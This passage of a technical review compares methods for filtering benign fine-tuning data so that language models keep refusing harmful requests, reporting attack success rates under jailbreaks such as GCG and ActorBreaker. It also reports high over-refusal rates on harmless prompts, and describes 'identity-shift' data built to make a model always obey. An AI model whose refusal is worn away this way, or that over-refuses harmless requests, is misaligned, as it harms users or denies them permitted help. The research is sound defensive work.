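| True-or-false question | (2, 3) | (1, 3.5) | 3.6 | 3.4 | −0.2 |

The essay's training answer is the furthest along the compliance direction, at 5.6. But the model's own answer would already have been at 5.0, so training on the essay changes little. The brainstorming example's training answer is only at 4.2, but it gets the highest score because the gap between it and the model's own answer is larger.

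Generating the model's own answer to every prompt would be slow, so Zhang and colleagues used the hidden state at the prompt's last token instead. To check this shortcut, they compared the average scores of several datasets with GPT-4's ratings of how compliant the answers were, and found correlations above 0.9 in all three models. But these correlations use averages over whole datasets, some of which consist of stock acceptances and refusals. A score can separate "Sure!" from "I cannot comply with that" and still rank two ordinary Alpaca examples poorly.

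Both methods are faster than the gradient score. When Zhang and colleagues ranked 10,000 Alpaca examples on one GPU, LARF took about 10 minutes, DataShield took 30, and the gradient score took three and a half hours.

### Training on the two ends of the ranking

The largest effects come from fine-tuning on only the 1,000 highest-ranked or the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' attack success rates (ASRs) for Llama 3.1 on DirectHarm4, as judged by the classifier Llama Guard 3. The original model's ASR was 11.00%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 random examples raised it to 26.25% when the examples came from Alpaca and 21.50% when they came from Dolly.

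| Ranking method | Alpaca, highest 1,000 | Alpaca, lowest 1,000 | Dolly, highest 1,000 | Dolly, lowest 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DataShield | 47.00% | 0.75% | 84.75% | 3.25% |
| LARF | 38.25% | 0.00% | 82.75% | 5.50% |
| Gradient score | 28.50% | 4.00% | 75.75% | 31.50% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40.25% | 18.75% | 40.75% | 55.25% |

The last row shows the results when Zhang and colleagues instead used Llama Guard to rank the training examples by how likely each was to be unsafe. Llama Guard is a toxicity filter, a classifier that flags harmful text, and developers already use such filters to screen training data. The ranking helped a little on Alpaca, but on Dolly it was backwards for Llama 3.1, where the examples ranked safest did more damage than those ranked most dangerous. With Llama 3, the 1,000 Dolly examples ranked safest still gave an ASR of 66.75%. A toxicity filter estimates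 whether a text is harmful, not whether training on it weakens refusal.

LARF and DataShield are both far better than the filter at separating the examples that weaken safety most from those that weaken it least. It's harder to say which of the two is better, because DataShield usually did better in its developers' tests but often by only a few points, and results vary a lot between papers. Training Llama 3.1 on 1,000 random Dolly examples gave an attack success rate of 21.50% in Zhang and colleagues' experiments and 54.00% in Li and colleagues', although both averaged three random draws and used similar settings.

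Some of the published comparisons are also plainly wrong. Both papers include SEAL, which trains a separate model to rank examples, but their tables give no usable evidence about it. In Li and colleagues' tables, SEAL's ASRs after training on its highest-ranked and lowest-ranked data are identical in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, which would almost never happen with two different training sets. In Zhang and colleagues' tables they are identical in 16 of 18, and nearly all the numbers match Li and colleagues', so the error was probably copied.

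### Removing a fifth of the data

Removing the worst examples in a dataset and training on the rest is a more realistic test than training on 1,000 examples. Zhang and colleagues sampled 10,000 examples each from Alpaca and Dolly, removed the 20% with the highest scores and fine-tuned on the remaining 8,000. These are the ASRs for Llama 3.1.

| Training data | Alpaca, DirectHarm4 | Alpaca, HarmBench | Dolly, DirectHarm4 | Dolly, HarmBench |
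| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 11.00% | 9.50% | 11.00% | 9.50% |
| All 10,000 examples | 61.75% | 47.50% | 80.50% | 80.00% |
| 20% removed by gradient score | 52.00% | 34.00% | 71.50% | 70.50% |
| 20% removed by LARF | 39.50% | 18.00% | 50.25% | 52.00% |
| 20% removed by DataShield | 32.50% | 14.50% | 47.00% | 37.50% |

Removing the examples prevented much of the damage, but models fine-tuned on the filtered data still answered more harmful requests on DirectHarm4 than the original model did. They answered about three times as many after training on Alpaca and more than four times as many after Dolly. The remaining 8,000 examples include everything in the middle of the ranking, and fine-tuning on them involves eight times as much training as the 1,000-example runs.

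The best result in relative terms was Llama 3 on Alpaca, where DataShield reduced the ASR on DirectHarm4 from 23.75% to 14.25%, close to the original model's 12.75%, though there was much less damage to prevent. The results for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 on Dolly are less trustworthy. One filter has the same three ASRs for both models, and Llama 3's results with the gradient score are identical to Qwen2.5's with no filtering, so at least some of those numbers must be in the wrong place. The Llama 3.1 results have no such repeats, although the original models' ASRs for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 look swapped when compared with Li and colleagues' figures. If so, Llama 3.1 started nearer 13% than 11%, which makes little difference.

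A bigger weakness is that Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their filter with removing 2,000 examples at random. Wu, Qi and colleagues ran that comparison for LARF while testing a different method that is also called *DataShield*. They removed 20% of Alpaca or Dolly and measured the ASR on HarmBench.

| Model and dataset | Nothing removed | 20% removed at random | 20% removed by LARF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
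| Phi-3-medium, Alpaca | 76.0% | 70.2% | 34.1% |
| Phi-3-medium, Dolly | 78.5% | 73.1% | 35.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B, Alpaca | 51.3% | 49.2% | 30.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B, Dolly | 63.2% | 49.8% | 32.2% |

For Phi-3, random removal helped little, so nearly all of LARF's benefit came from its choice of examples. For Gemma on Dolly, random removal accounted for 13.4 of the 31 points. Without this control, those 13.4 points would have looked like an effect of the filter.

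Wu and colleagues argued that one average direction is too crude to represent safety. Their method keeps 16 directions for harmful answers and 16 for refusals in each of three models, and measures how much of an example's hidden state lies along each set. After training on Alpaca, Phi-3's ASR was 23.5% with their method, compared with 34.1% with LARF. The improvement might come from the extra directions or from using three models. An experiment meant to isolate the effect of the extra directions doesn't settle this, because its figures for the single-average version are identical to LARF's.

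They also measured how well models trained on the filtered data followed ordinary instructions. LARF lowered the win rate on this test by 1.9 or 2.0 points in all eight combinations of model and dataset, and random removal lowered it by 1.6 or 1.7. Results from four different models are rarely this uniform, so the other numbers in the paper should be treated with some caution.

Li, Song and colleagues, however, found that LARF did better than random selection on very different data. They ranked two multilingual datasets of more than 200,000 examples each and fine-tuned four models on the lowest-ranked 20%. With LARF's ranking, the models gave on average between 31.5% and 56.4% as many harmful answers as models trained on a random 20%. Of 4,800 answers from the study's fine-tuned models, human labellers marked 1,826 as unsafe and Llama Guard marked 1,872. The group's own method, MMSafe, combines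 several layers, including some chosen for each language. It beat LARF on three of the four models and matched it on the fourth.

### Smaller gains on code, medicine and maths

Alpaca and Dolly are general instruction datasets, but companies often fine-tune models for narrower tasks. Li and colleagues tested LARF on programming problems (Magicoder), medical research questions (PubMedQA) and maths problems (MetaMath). They sampled 10,000 examples from each dataset, removed the 2,000 that LARF ranked highest and compared the result with random removal. GPT-4o scored the harmfulness of the answers to DirectHarm4, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer received the highest score. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1.

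| Training data | ASR, random removal | ASR, LARF | Task score, random removal | Task score, LARF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 14.50% | 10.25% | 62.50 | 62.80 |
| Medicine | 11.00% | 10.25% | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Maths | 14.50% | 14.50% | 28.36 | 29.02 |

The models performed their tasks about as well with LARF as with random removal, but the safety gains were small. LARF's improvement over random removal was 17 fewer harmful answers on code and three fewer on medicine. Li and colleagues averaged the random baseline over three runs but did not report how much results varied, so the medical result could easily be noise. Among the other models, the largest gains were 6 points, for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 on code.

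There was probably less damage to prevent in these tests, because the researchers trained only two of the weight matrices in each layer, compared with all of them in the 1,000-example runs. The type of data matters too. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusal in every run of the seven main models, while fine-tuning on maths or medical questions hardly changed it, except in one model fine-tuned on maths.

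LARF's results on larger models were mixed. On the medical data, it lowered the ASR of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 26.25% to 20.25%, but it lowered the ASR of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 only from 56.50% to 55.75%.

### What the lowest-ranked examples teach

The examples that LARF ranked highest tend to have long, point-by-point answers. Of the top 1,000 Alpaca examples for Llama 3.1, 872 had point-by-point answers, compared with about 276 per 1,000 in the whole dataset. Answers in the top 1,000 averaged 349 tokens, against 138 overall. Zhang and colleagues also found long answers at the top of their ranking, many of them to open questions and brainstorming prompts. The examples they published include reflections on parenting and advice on tricking your mother into believing that you're ill, so data labelled "benign" is not always clearly harmless.

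The answers at the other end are very short. The lowest-ranked Dolly answers for Llama 3 averaged 14 tokens. Zhang and colleagues' examples include a statement that cats don't have wings and a sentence about where Keanu Reeves and his parents come from.

Both methods may therefore work partly by removing long answers. Neither team compared its score with dropping the longest 20% of answers, which would be much easier. Removing long answers also removes more text than removing the same number of examples at random, so the random control doesn't fully match the amount of training.

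The lowest-ranked examples might include refusals. Alpaca and Dolly both contain safety-related examples, which Qi and colleagues removed before their tests. If any remained in the data used here, a score based on closeness to refusals would tend to rank them lowest, and training on them would directly reinforce refusal. That could explain why training on the lowest-ranked 1,000 examples often made models safer than they were before fine-tuning. In Li and colleagues' tests, training on the lowest-ranked Alpaca examples reduced Llama 3.1's ASR on DirectHarm4 from 13.25% to 0.25%. Zhang and colleagues published only three low-ranked examples, none of which contains a refusal, and neither team counted refusals in the full set.

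Neither team tested for over-refusal after filtering. A model with an ASR near zero might also have become so terse that its answers to harmful requests contain nothing useful. Zhang and colleagues used XSTest only to check their scoring shortcut, and didn't measure the filtered models' performance on ordinary tasks. Li and colleagues used 110 borderline prompts to choose LARF's layer, and could have counted refusals on them again after fine-tuning.

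## Filtering by loss, for whole examples and single tokens

Loss-based filters train one or two extra models and use their losses on each example to decide what to remove, whereas gradient scores and activation-based filters estimate an example's effect before any training. If a model trained partly on safe data gives an answer a much lower probability than a model trained without that data, learning the answer probably works against the safe behaviour. An early filter of this kind, in *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models* (2023), fine-tunes a model on the whole dataset, trains it again on safe examples, and removes the examples it forgets most in the second round.

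### SEAL's two nested problems

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, gave every training example an adjustable weight and searched for the weights that would lead to the safest fine-tuned model. Write z₁ to z_N for the fine-tuning examples, s₁ to s_M for a separate set of safe examples, and σᵢ(ω) for the weight of example i, where ω holds one adjustable number per example. The search involves two problems, one inside the other:

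inner: θ*(ω) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ σᵢ(ω) ℓ(θ; zᵢ)

outer: choose ω to minimise (1/M) Σⱼ ℓ(θ*(ω); sⱼ)

The inner problem is ordinary fine-tuning, except that examples with larger weights count for more. The outer problem adjusts those example weights so that the resulting model has a low loss on the safe examples. This nested setup is called bilevel optimisation.

Solving it directly would mean fine-tuning the model again for every set of weights. Shen and colleagues instead train two copies of the model while they adjust the weights. Copy A learns from the safe set and the weighted fine-tuning data, and copy B learns only from the weighted fine-tuning data. Each time an example comes up, its number in ω changes according to

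change in ω = −α × (loss under A − loss under B) × ∇σ(ω),

where α is a step size and ∇σ(ω) is the direction that raises the example's weight. If A has a much higher loss than B, the example conflicts with the safe data and its weight falls. Here are three examples with invented losses.

| Example | Loss under A | Loss under B | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recipe | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Harmful answer | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
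| Hard maths problem | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 |

The harmful answer loses the most weight. After training, SEAL keeps the examples with the largest weights, usually 80% of the dataset, and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the aligned model on them.

Two copies take a lot of memory, so Shen and colleagues also wrote a version without copy B, which they used in their experiments. It assumes that a large enough model could fit every example almost perfectly, so B's loss would be close to zero. Without B's loss for comparison, an example loses weight simply for having a high loss under A. In the table, the maths problem would rank worst. The rankings they published fit this concern. Of the three bottom-ranked examples for Llama 3, one gives a friendly answer about training a dog to attack people. The other two are a reading-comprehension question about a Lincolnshire village and a sentence giving the location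 of the European University Association's headquarters.

### SEAL on mixed and on benign data

Shen and colleagues ran their main tests on data that included openly harmful examples. Their RedOrca dataset combines 90,000 ordinary instructions from the public SlimOrca collection with 22,000 potentially unsafe exchanges from Anthropic's red-teaming data, in which people tried to get harmful answers from a model. They ran only one test on purely benign data, using 49,900 examples from the related OpenOrca collection.

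The results are win rates instead of attack success rates (ASRs). GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on all the data, so 50% means no improvement. HEx-PHI and Anthropic's HH dialogues test safety, and SlimOrca tests task performance.

| Training data and model | Selection | HH | HEx-PHI | SlimOrca |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed, Llama 3 | Random 80% | 50.8% | 56.3% | 50.8% |
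| Mixed, Llama 3 | SEAL's 80% | 60.2% | 69.3% | 53.9% |
| Benign, Llama 2 | Random 90% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 48.8% |
| Benign, Llama 2 | SEAL's 90% | 52.0% | 52.6% | 49.8% |

SEAL clearly beat random selection on the mixed data. On the benign data, it gained about two points on HH and did slightly worse than random selection on HEx-PHI.

Even the mixed result may have little to do with refusal. The "safe" set was another 112,000 examples from SlimOrca, so SEAL could succeed by learning to tell SlimOrca text from red-teaming text. Harmful examples also made up just under 20% of RedOrca, almost exactly the share SEAL removed. In the benign test, the safe set came from Alpaca, and training on Alpaca itself weakens refusal. *Two to Tango* (2026) proposes choosing the safe references together with the task examples, because a fixed set may only weakly constrain fine-tuning.

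Some of the safety gain also comes from training on less data. On Merlinite, a 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on a random 20% of RedOrca raised the safety win rate by 15.2 points over using all of it. Fine-tuning on the 20% that SEAL ranked highest raised it by 14.2 or 14.5 points, depending on which smaller model was used for the ranking. SEAL beat random selection only when most of the data was kept. At 80%, it raised the win rate by 15.7 or 19.1 points, compared with 5.0 for random selection.

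Other researchers' tests are less favourable to SEAL. Repeated figures make the LARF study's ranking results for SEAL unreliable, but they don't appear in its removal test on benign code, medical and maths data. In that test, Li and colleagues found that SEAL gave a lower ASR than random removal in five of the nine combinations of model and dataset and a higher ASR in four, with an average difference close to zero. The worst case was Llama 3.1 on medical data, where the ASR was 18% with SEAL and 11% with random removal.

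SEAL can fail on mixed data too. In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate was 98% both with no filter and with SEAL, and 1% with their own gradient-based filter.

A likely weakness of SEAL is that its weights are concentrated on a few examples. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, found that the top 5% of RedOrca examples held 42% of the total weight. Most of the others had weights near zero, which makes them hard to rank reliably, and the cutoff for a filter that keeps 80% of examples falls among them. Shi and colleagues added a penalty for uneven weights, which cut the top 5%'s share to 13%.

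They then tested both versions on 25,000 medical answers, including 5,000 high-risk ones that they had deliberately left in. They measured the share of answers to patients that a judge model rated safe, which isn't the same as measuring refusals of harmful requests. For Llama 3.1, that share was 57.3% after training on all the data, 62.9% after removing a random fifth, 64.7% with SEAL and 69.3% with the new version. SEAL therefore beat random removal by less than two percentage points.

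SEAL is also slow. Shen and colleagues took 14 to 20 hours to train the ranker for Merlinite, compared with 16 hours for ordinary fine-tuning, although the ranking can be reused for other models. In Li and colleagues' comparison, SEAL took six hours on eight GPUs to filter Alpaca, while LARF took half an hour on one.

### Damage spread through an answer

Removing a whole example also removes whatever it would have taught the model about the task. In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether the damage to safety might come from particular tokens rather than whole examples.

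They fine-tuned a model on RedOrca and compared its predictions at each token with those of the original aligned model and a "safety-degraded" model trained on harmful answers. For each comparison they used the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Where the fine-tuned model had moved away from the aligned model and towards the degraded one, they treated the token as a sign of damage.

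The largest shifts came in the first few tokens, where refusals usually begin. Some later tokens also shifted a lot, including words with no harmful meaning. Leaving the first five tokens of every answer out of the training loss made the model safer but worsened its performance on SlimOrca, where many answers are very short. If the correct response to a reading question is "D: advise people about safe driving in winter", the first five tokens contain the choice the model is supposed to learn.

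These results support the idea that useful and damaging signals occur in the same answer. But about one-fifth of RedOrca is harmful, so the results don't show how often the two mix within benign examples.

### Scoring a five-token answer

Li, Liu and colleagues' method, TOSS, needs two reference models, both made from the aligned model with LoRA. They train the safety-degraded model on harmful requests with harmful answers, and the utility-oriented model on good examples of the task. Each token in the fine-tuning data then gets the score

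score = loss under the utility-oriented model − loss under the safety-degraded model.

A high score means the token is much more typical of harmful answers than of the task. TOSS ranks all the answer tokens in the dataset together and drops the top 10% from the training loss.

The table below gives invented losses for the five-token answer "Sure, boil the pasta" to a cooking question. The last column gives the loss of the model being fine-tuned.

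| Token | Utility-oriented model | Safety-degraded model | Score | Model being fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sure | 2.3 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| , | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| boil | 1.1 | 1.9 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| the | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| pasta | 0.6 | 1.4 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

A score of 1.9 means that the degraded model gives "Sure" about 6.7 times (e^1.9) the probability that the utility-oriented model does. If the cutoff for the top 10% is 1.0, TOSS drops only "Sure" from the training loss, reducing the answer's total from 4.0 to 2.5. "Sure" stays in the text, so the model still uses it as context when predicting "boil", but no gradient pushes the model to begin an answer that way.

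A filter for whole examples would probably keep all of the answer, including "Sure", because the answer's average score is only 0.08.

Ranking all the tokens together also matters. When Li, Liu and colleagues instead dropped a fixed share of the tokens in each answer, safety was much worse, because harmful answers kept many of their damaging tokens.

### Improving the degraded model with TOSS-Pro

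TOSS depends on how well the degraded model represents harmful answers, so TOSS-Pro improves that model in rounds. It scores every token and collects a set number of examples, starting with those that contain the highest-scoring tokens. It then adds these examples to the harmful training data, trains the degraded model further and scores the tokens again. The utility-oriented model stays the same throughout.

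After two rounds, TOSS-Pro's win rate for Llama 3 on HEx-PHI was 93.8%, compared with 87.5% for TOSS. Adding randomly chosen examples instead of high-scoring ones gave 87.4%, so the gain came from the selection.

### Results against example-level filtering

Li, Liu and colleagues ran their main comparison on RedOrca, which is also mixed data. They used GPT-4o to judge win rates and keyword matching to measure attack success rate.

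| Method | Llama 3, HEx-PHI win rate | Llama 3, HEx-PHI ASR | Llama 3, SlimOrca win rate | Llama 2, HEx-PHI ASR | Llama 2, SlimOrca win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 50.0% | 87.0% | 50.0% | 87.6% | 50.0% |
| Random tokens dropped | 65.0% | 82.7% | 48.0% | 87.3% | 52.7% |
| SEAL | 68.8% | 73.9% | 57.4% | 82.4% | 52.5% |
| TOSS | 87.5% | 54.5% | 68.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| TOSS-Pro | 93.8% | 43.6% | 68.9% | 59.1% | 60.7% |

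TOSS did better than SEAL on both safety and the task, but the win rates overstate the models' safety. Dropping random tokens raised Llama 3's win rate by 15 points but lowered its ASR by only 4, and even the best filter left an ASR of 43.6%. The true rate may be lower, because keyword matching could easily miss some of the published refusals, which open with phrases like "Oh no, little one!"

The comparison with SEAL was also uneven. Every method dropped 10% of the data, measured in tokens for TOSS and in examples for SEAL. Almost 20% of the examples were harmful, so SEAL could remove only about half of the harmful ones. Li, Liu and colleagues report that TOSS stayed ahead at every other removal percentage they tried, and that it also beat a version of itself that used the same scores to remove whole examples. The comparison between the two versions of TOSS is better evidence for filtering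 by token, because only the unit of removal changes.

TOSS also worked on 45,000 maths problems mixed with 11,000 harmful examples. Its win rate on HEx-PHI was 93.2%, compared with 53.0% for SEAL, and its accuracy on grade-school maths was 63.0%, compared with 60.6%. Over-refusal didn't rise on SlimOrca, where Llama 3 refused 0.95% of requests with TOSS and 1.19% with no filter. But SlimOrca's requests are ordinary, so it is an easier test than XSTest, whose prompts sound alarming.

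The evidence on benign data is much thinner. Li, Liu and colleagues combined the 90,000 SlimOrca examples with damaging benign examples found by He and colleagues and 400 "identity-shift" examples, which Qi and colleagues had written to turn a model into an assistant that always obeys. The identity-shift examples contain nothing openly harmful, but they are meant to break refusal, so this isn't a test of ordinary benign data. TOSS's win rate on HEx-PHI was 55.75%, and SEAL's was 55.57%, a difference of less than one request in 330. TOSS did better on HH (57.6% against 51.8%) and SlimOrca (60.6% against 52.4%). The comparison included no random baseline or ASR.

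### The cost of a safety-degraded model

TOSS requires two extra LoRA training runs to produce its reference models, which then both process the whole dataset. Each round of TOSS-Pro adds another training run and scoring pass. Models with the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can share the results. Tokens chosen with Llama 3 also improved safety in two smaller Llama 3.2 models.

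The degraded model also requires a collection of harmful answers, and its builder has to keep a model that readily complies with harmful requests. SEAL needs only safe data. In the Llama 2 experiments, 1,300 harmful examples were enough for TOSS to work well. With 500, its win rate on HEx-PHI fell to 43.8%, worse than no filtering. TOSS-Pro raised the win rate to 73.9% from the same weak start, but it could draw on 22,000 harmful examples in RedOrca. A benign dataset has no such examples, and Li, Liu and colleagues didn't test TOSS-Pro on one.

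The harmful reference data also came from the same Anthropic collection as RedOrca's harmful examples, which probably made those examples easier to spot. Li, Liu and colleagues tried to check this by leaving privacy violations out of the reference data and adding privacy-related harmful examples from another source to the fine-tuning data. The ASR on HEx-PHI was 53.0% with TOSS and 87.6% without it. But these figures cover all of HEx-PHI's categories, so they don't show how well TOSS handled the new privacy examples.

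*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) finds safety-related tokens by comparing the aligned model's predictions with those of its base model, the version before safety training, so it doesn't need a model trained on harmful answers. It keeps these tokens in the training data but limits how far fine-tuning can change the model's predictions for them. Across four model families and datasets with 0 to 10% harmful examples, the ASR on HarmBench ranged from 13.5% to 29.5%.

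## Removing a fifth of a million-example dataset

*DataShield* tested its method by removing 2,000 examples from samples of 10,000. The datasets that developers use to turn a newly trained model into an assistant can be a hundred times larger. Filtering them could matter a lot, because this stage may have a large effect on how safely a model behaves. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models came from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning, though the team didn't extend this finding to other models.

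Reddy and colleagues filtered the full Tulu 3 dataset, a public mixture of 939,343 chat, maths, code and safety examples. They called their scoring method SimpleLoRIF and the filtered dataset SafeTulu.

### Shrinking a gradient to 64 numbers per layer

An example's gradient has one entry per weight, so storing a million full gradients is impractical. SimpleLoRIF compresses them with a simplified version of the method that Li, Le and colleagues (2026) introduced in *LoRIF*.

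It starts by computing gradients only for the last four transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up a model. Gradient computation runs backwards from the output, so stopping after four blocks skips most of the backward pass, which normally takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

Each block contains several linear layers, each with its own weight matrix. For one such matrix, the gradient is a sum over the tokens in the example:

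G = Σₜ dₜ xₜᵀ

Here xₜ is the layer's input at token t, and dₜ is how fast the loss would change with each of the layer's outputs at that token. SimpleLoRIF multiplies every xₜ and dₜ by fixed random matrices that reduce them to 32 numbers each, then adds up the outer products of the reduced vectors to get M, a 32 by 32 matrix. For a 1,024 by 3,072 weight matrix, the full gradient has 3.1 million entries, while M has 1,024 and can be computed without building the full gradient. Random projection preserves dot products on average, so examples with similar gradients should still look similar.

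The last compression step approximates M as uvᵀ, the product of two vectors of 32 numbers each. Storing u and v takes 64 numbers instead of 32 × 32 = 1,024. The approximation works because a few patterns usually account for most of a single example's gradient.

The similarity between two examples is then

similarity = Σ over layers of (u · u′)(v · v′).

This gives the same answer as rebuilding both matrices, multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. For example, let u = (1, 2), v = (3, 1), u′ = (2, 0) and v′ = (1, 1). The first rebuilt matrix has rows (3, 1) and (6, 2), and the second has rows (2, 2) and (0, 0). Multiplying matching entries and adding them gives 6 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 8, the same as 2 × 4 from the shorter method.

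LoRIF also corrects for the curvature of the loss, meaning how the gradients change as the weights change. Reddy and colleagues dropped this correction because they only needed to rank examples. The correction can change the ranking, so their reason is incomplete, but dropping it may make little difference. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) filtered data using gradient scores with and without a curvature correction, and the corrected scores did only slightly better.

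Reddy and colleagues chose four blocks after testing how well gradient similarity predicted which maths questions a model would newly answer correctly after training. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen newly solved question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen question that was not newly solved. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Four blocks gave 0.684, two gave 0.65, and six or eight added little. The settings therefore come from a maths test, where the method was only moderately accurate, and may not be the best ones for safety.

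Scoring all of Tulu 3 with the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 took 61 minutes on eight H100s, Nvidia chips common in AI data centres. The older gradient score would need nearly two weeks on one GPU to do the same job, at the speed measured in DataShield's timing test. Much of the time saved probably comes from using a far smaller model.

### Testing SafeTulu

Reddy and colleagues used 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a public collection of answers labelled for safety, as the harmful reference. They grouped these answers into clusters by gradient, scored each Tulu example against the average of its closest cluster, and removed the highest-scoring 20%, about 188,000 examples.

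They then fine-tuned four models on the rest and compared the results with four alternatives: keeping everything, removing 20% at random, removing the 20% that a Qwen 3 8B judge rated least safe, and removing 20% with He and colleagues' two-sided gradient score. Each result averages three training runs with different random seeds.

The safety tests used two automated jailbreaks, GCG and ActorBreaker, to try to make a model comply with harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. The HarmBench classifier scored the answers. These are the attack success rates (ASRs) under GCG.

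| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| 20% removed at random | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| 20% removed by judge | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| 20% removed by He and colleagues' score | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

The paper's headline result is that SafeTulu reduces ASR "by up to 22%". That is the relative fall for Qwen, from 47.7% to 37.0%, or about 11 percentage points. For Llama 8B, ASR fell by 40% in relative terms but by less than 5 points, and removing examples at random was enough to lower it by 2 points.

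The improvements under ActorBreaker were smaller. ASR fell from 43.0% to 36.3% for Qwen, from 42.7% to 39.7% for the small Llama, from 47.0% to 43.3% for Olmo and from 41.7% to 37.7% for the larger Llama. Some of these differences could be noise. So could SafeTulu's 5-point lead over the judge on Olmo under GCG, since both results had standard errors above 2 points. But SafeTulu had the lowest ASR for every model under both attacks, which is unlikely to be chance.

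Reddy and colleagues didn't report ASRs for the models before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the damage the filter prevented. The fall from 47.7% to 37.0% could be most of the way back to the starting point or only a small part of it. They also didn't report how often the models answered harmful requests without a jailbreak, which most other experiments on benign fine-tuning measure.

### Weak baselines

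The comparison with the judge is less informative than it looks. The judge gave each example a whole-number score from 0 to 5, and a random draw broke ties at the cutoff. In seven very different parts of Tulu 3, covering maths, code, tables and science, the judge filter removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of the examples in each. Such uniform rates suggest that nearly all of these examples tied and were removed or kept at random. If so, the filter removed only about 5% of the dataset because of the judge's scores and the other 15% at random.

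The results for different removal fractions fit this explanation. These are GCG ASRs for Llama 3.2 1B.

| Share removed | Judge | SimpleLoRIF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

When 5% or 10% of the data was removed, SimpleLoRIF was ahead by only 1.3 points, which is within the noise. It had a clear advantage at 20%, where it could still rank examples that the judge scored the same. At 40%, the benefit was gone. Reddy and colleagues suggested that both filters eventually run out of damaging examples and start removing ones that support safety. There was no random baseline at 40%, so it's also possible that training on much less data raises the ASR whichever examples are removed.

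The reference data may have made He and colleagues' method less effective here. In the original experiments, the safe reference consisted of refusals, but here it consisted of SafeRLHF answers labelled safe, which needn't be refusals. Some of those answers may also have been unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini judged 82.2% of the dataset's preferred answers unsafe, because annotators had marked the safer of two answers even when both were harmful. Reddy and colleagues used answers labelled safe rather than preferred ones, which should avoid much of this problem, but they didn't report checking that the answers were safe.

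SimpleLoRIF's success is somewhat surprising because its score is one-sided, and one-sided scores did badly at ranking examples in Alpaca and Dolly. SimpleLoRIF may have done better because it uses thousands of reference answers in separate clusters instead of the average of ten. Reddy and colleagues didn't test a two-sided version, so this is only a guess.

### Capability and over-refusal

SafeTulu models did about as well as the others on general knowledge, following instructions, maths, coding and medicine. For the larger Llama, accuracy went from 68.5% to 67.5% on grade-school maths and from 40.0% to 41.7% on harder maths problems.

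Filtering may not explain the rise in Qwen's instruction-following score from 37.2% to 46.1%, because removing examples at random gave 45.2%. The unfiltered result also had a standard error of 7.4 points, which suggests that one of the three runs went badly. The three small models' medical scores, 19% to 28%, are close to what guessing would give, so they provide little evidence of whether filtering helped or hurt.

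Filtering didn't noticeably increase over-refusal. On OR-Bench, which consists of harmless prompts that look dangerous, the larger Llama refused 68.6% of prompts after training on all of Tulu 3 and 66.5% after training on SafeTulu. The other models' refusal rates changed by less than 4 points. But with or without the filter, models trained on Tulu 3 refused a very high share of these harmless prompts, roughly 50% to 70%, and at least 30% of the attacks still worked on the small models.

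### What the filter removed

Reddy and colleagues looked for features that were more common among the removed examples than among the kept ones from the same part of Tulu 3. Three kinds of example stood out:

- **Tool-execution failures.** In one maths collection, where the answers include Python code and its output, examples with an error message were removed at 1.71 times the usual rate.
- **Narrative arithmetic.** The filter tended to remove word problems that carry quantities through a story, and to keep those that set up and solve equations.
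- **Direct coding tasks.** Requests such as "write a Python function" were removed at 1.74 times the usual rate in one collection, while calculus problems in the same collection were removed at about half the usual rate.

Reddy and colleagues suggested that short, direct tasks might teach a general habit of immediate compliance. Their own evidence is mixed. In CodeAlpaca, a collection of programming tasks, the filter removed high-level discussions of software design more often and answers with runnable code slightly less often. The removed examples were clearly shorter than the kept ones in only six of the 11 largest parts of the dataset.

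These patterns are all correlations. Testing whether error messages weaken refusal would require removing only the examples that contain them and retraining, which Reddy and colleagues proposed but did not do. Some patterns may also come from the reference data. English conversations were removed more often than those in other languages, perhaps because the SafeRLHF answers are in English.

The filter also removed 39.4% of WildJailbreak and 41.0% of WildGuardMix, two collections included in Tulu 3 to make models safer. One removed example was a plain refusal of a request for illegal pornography. A refusal can get a high one-sided score because it responds to the same kind of request as the unsafe reference answers.

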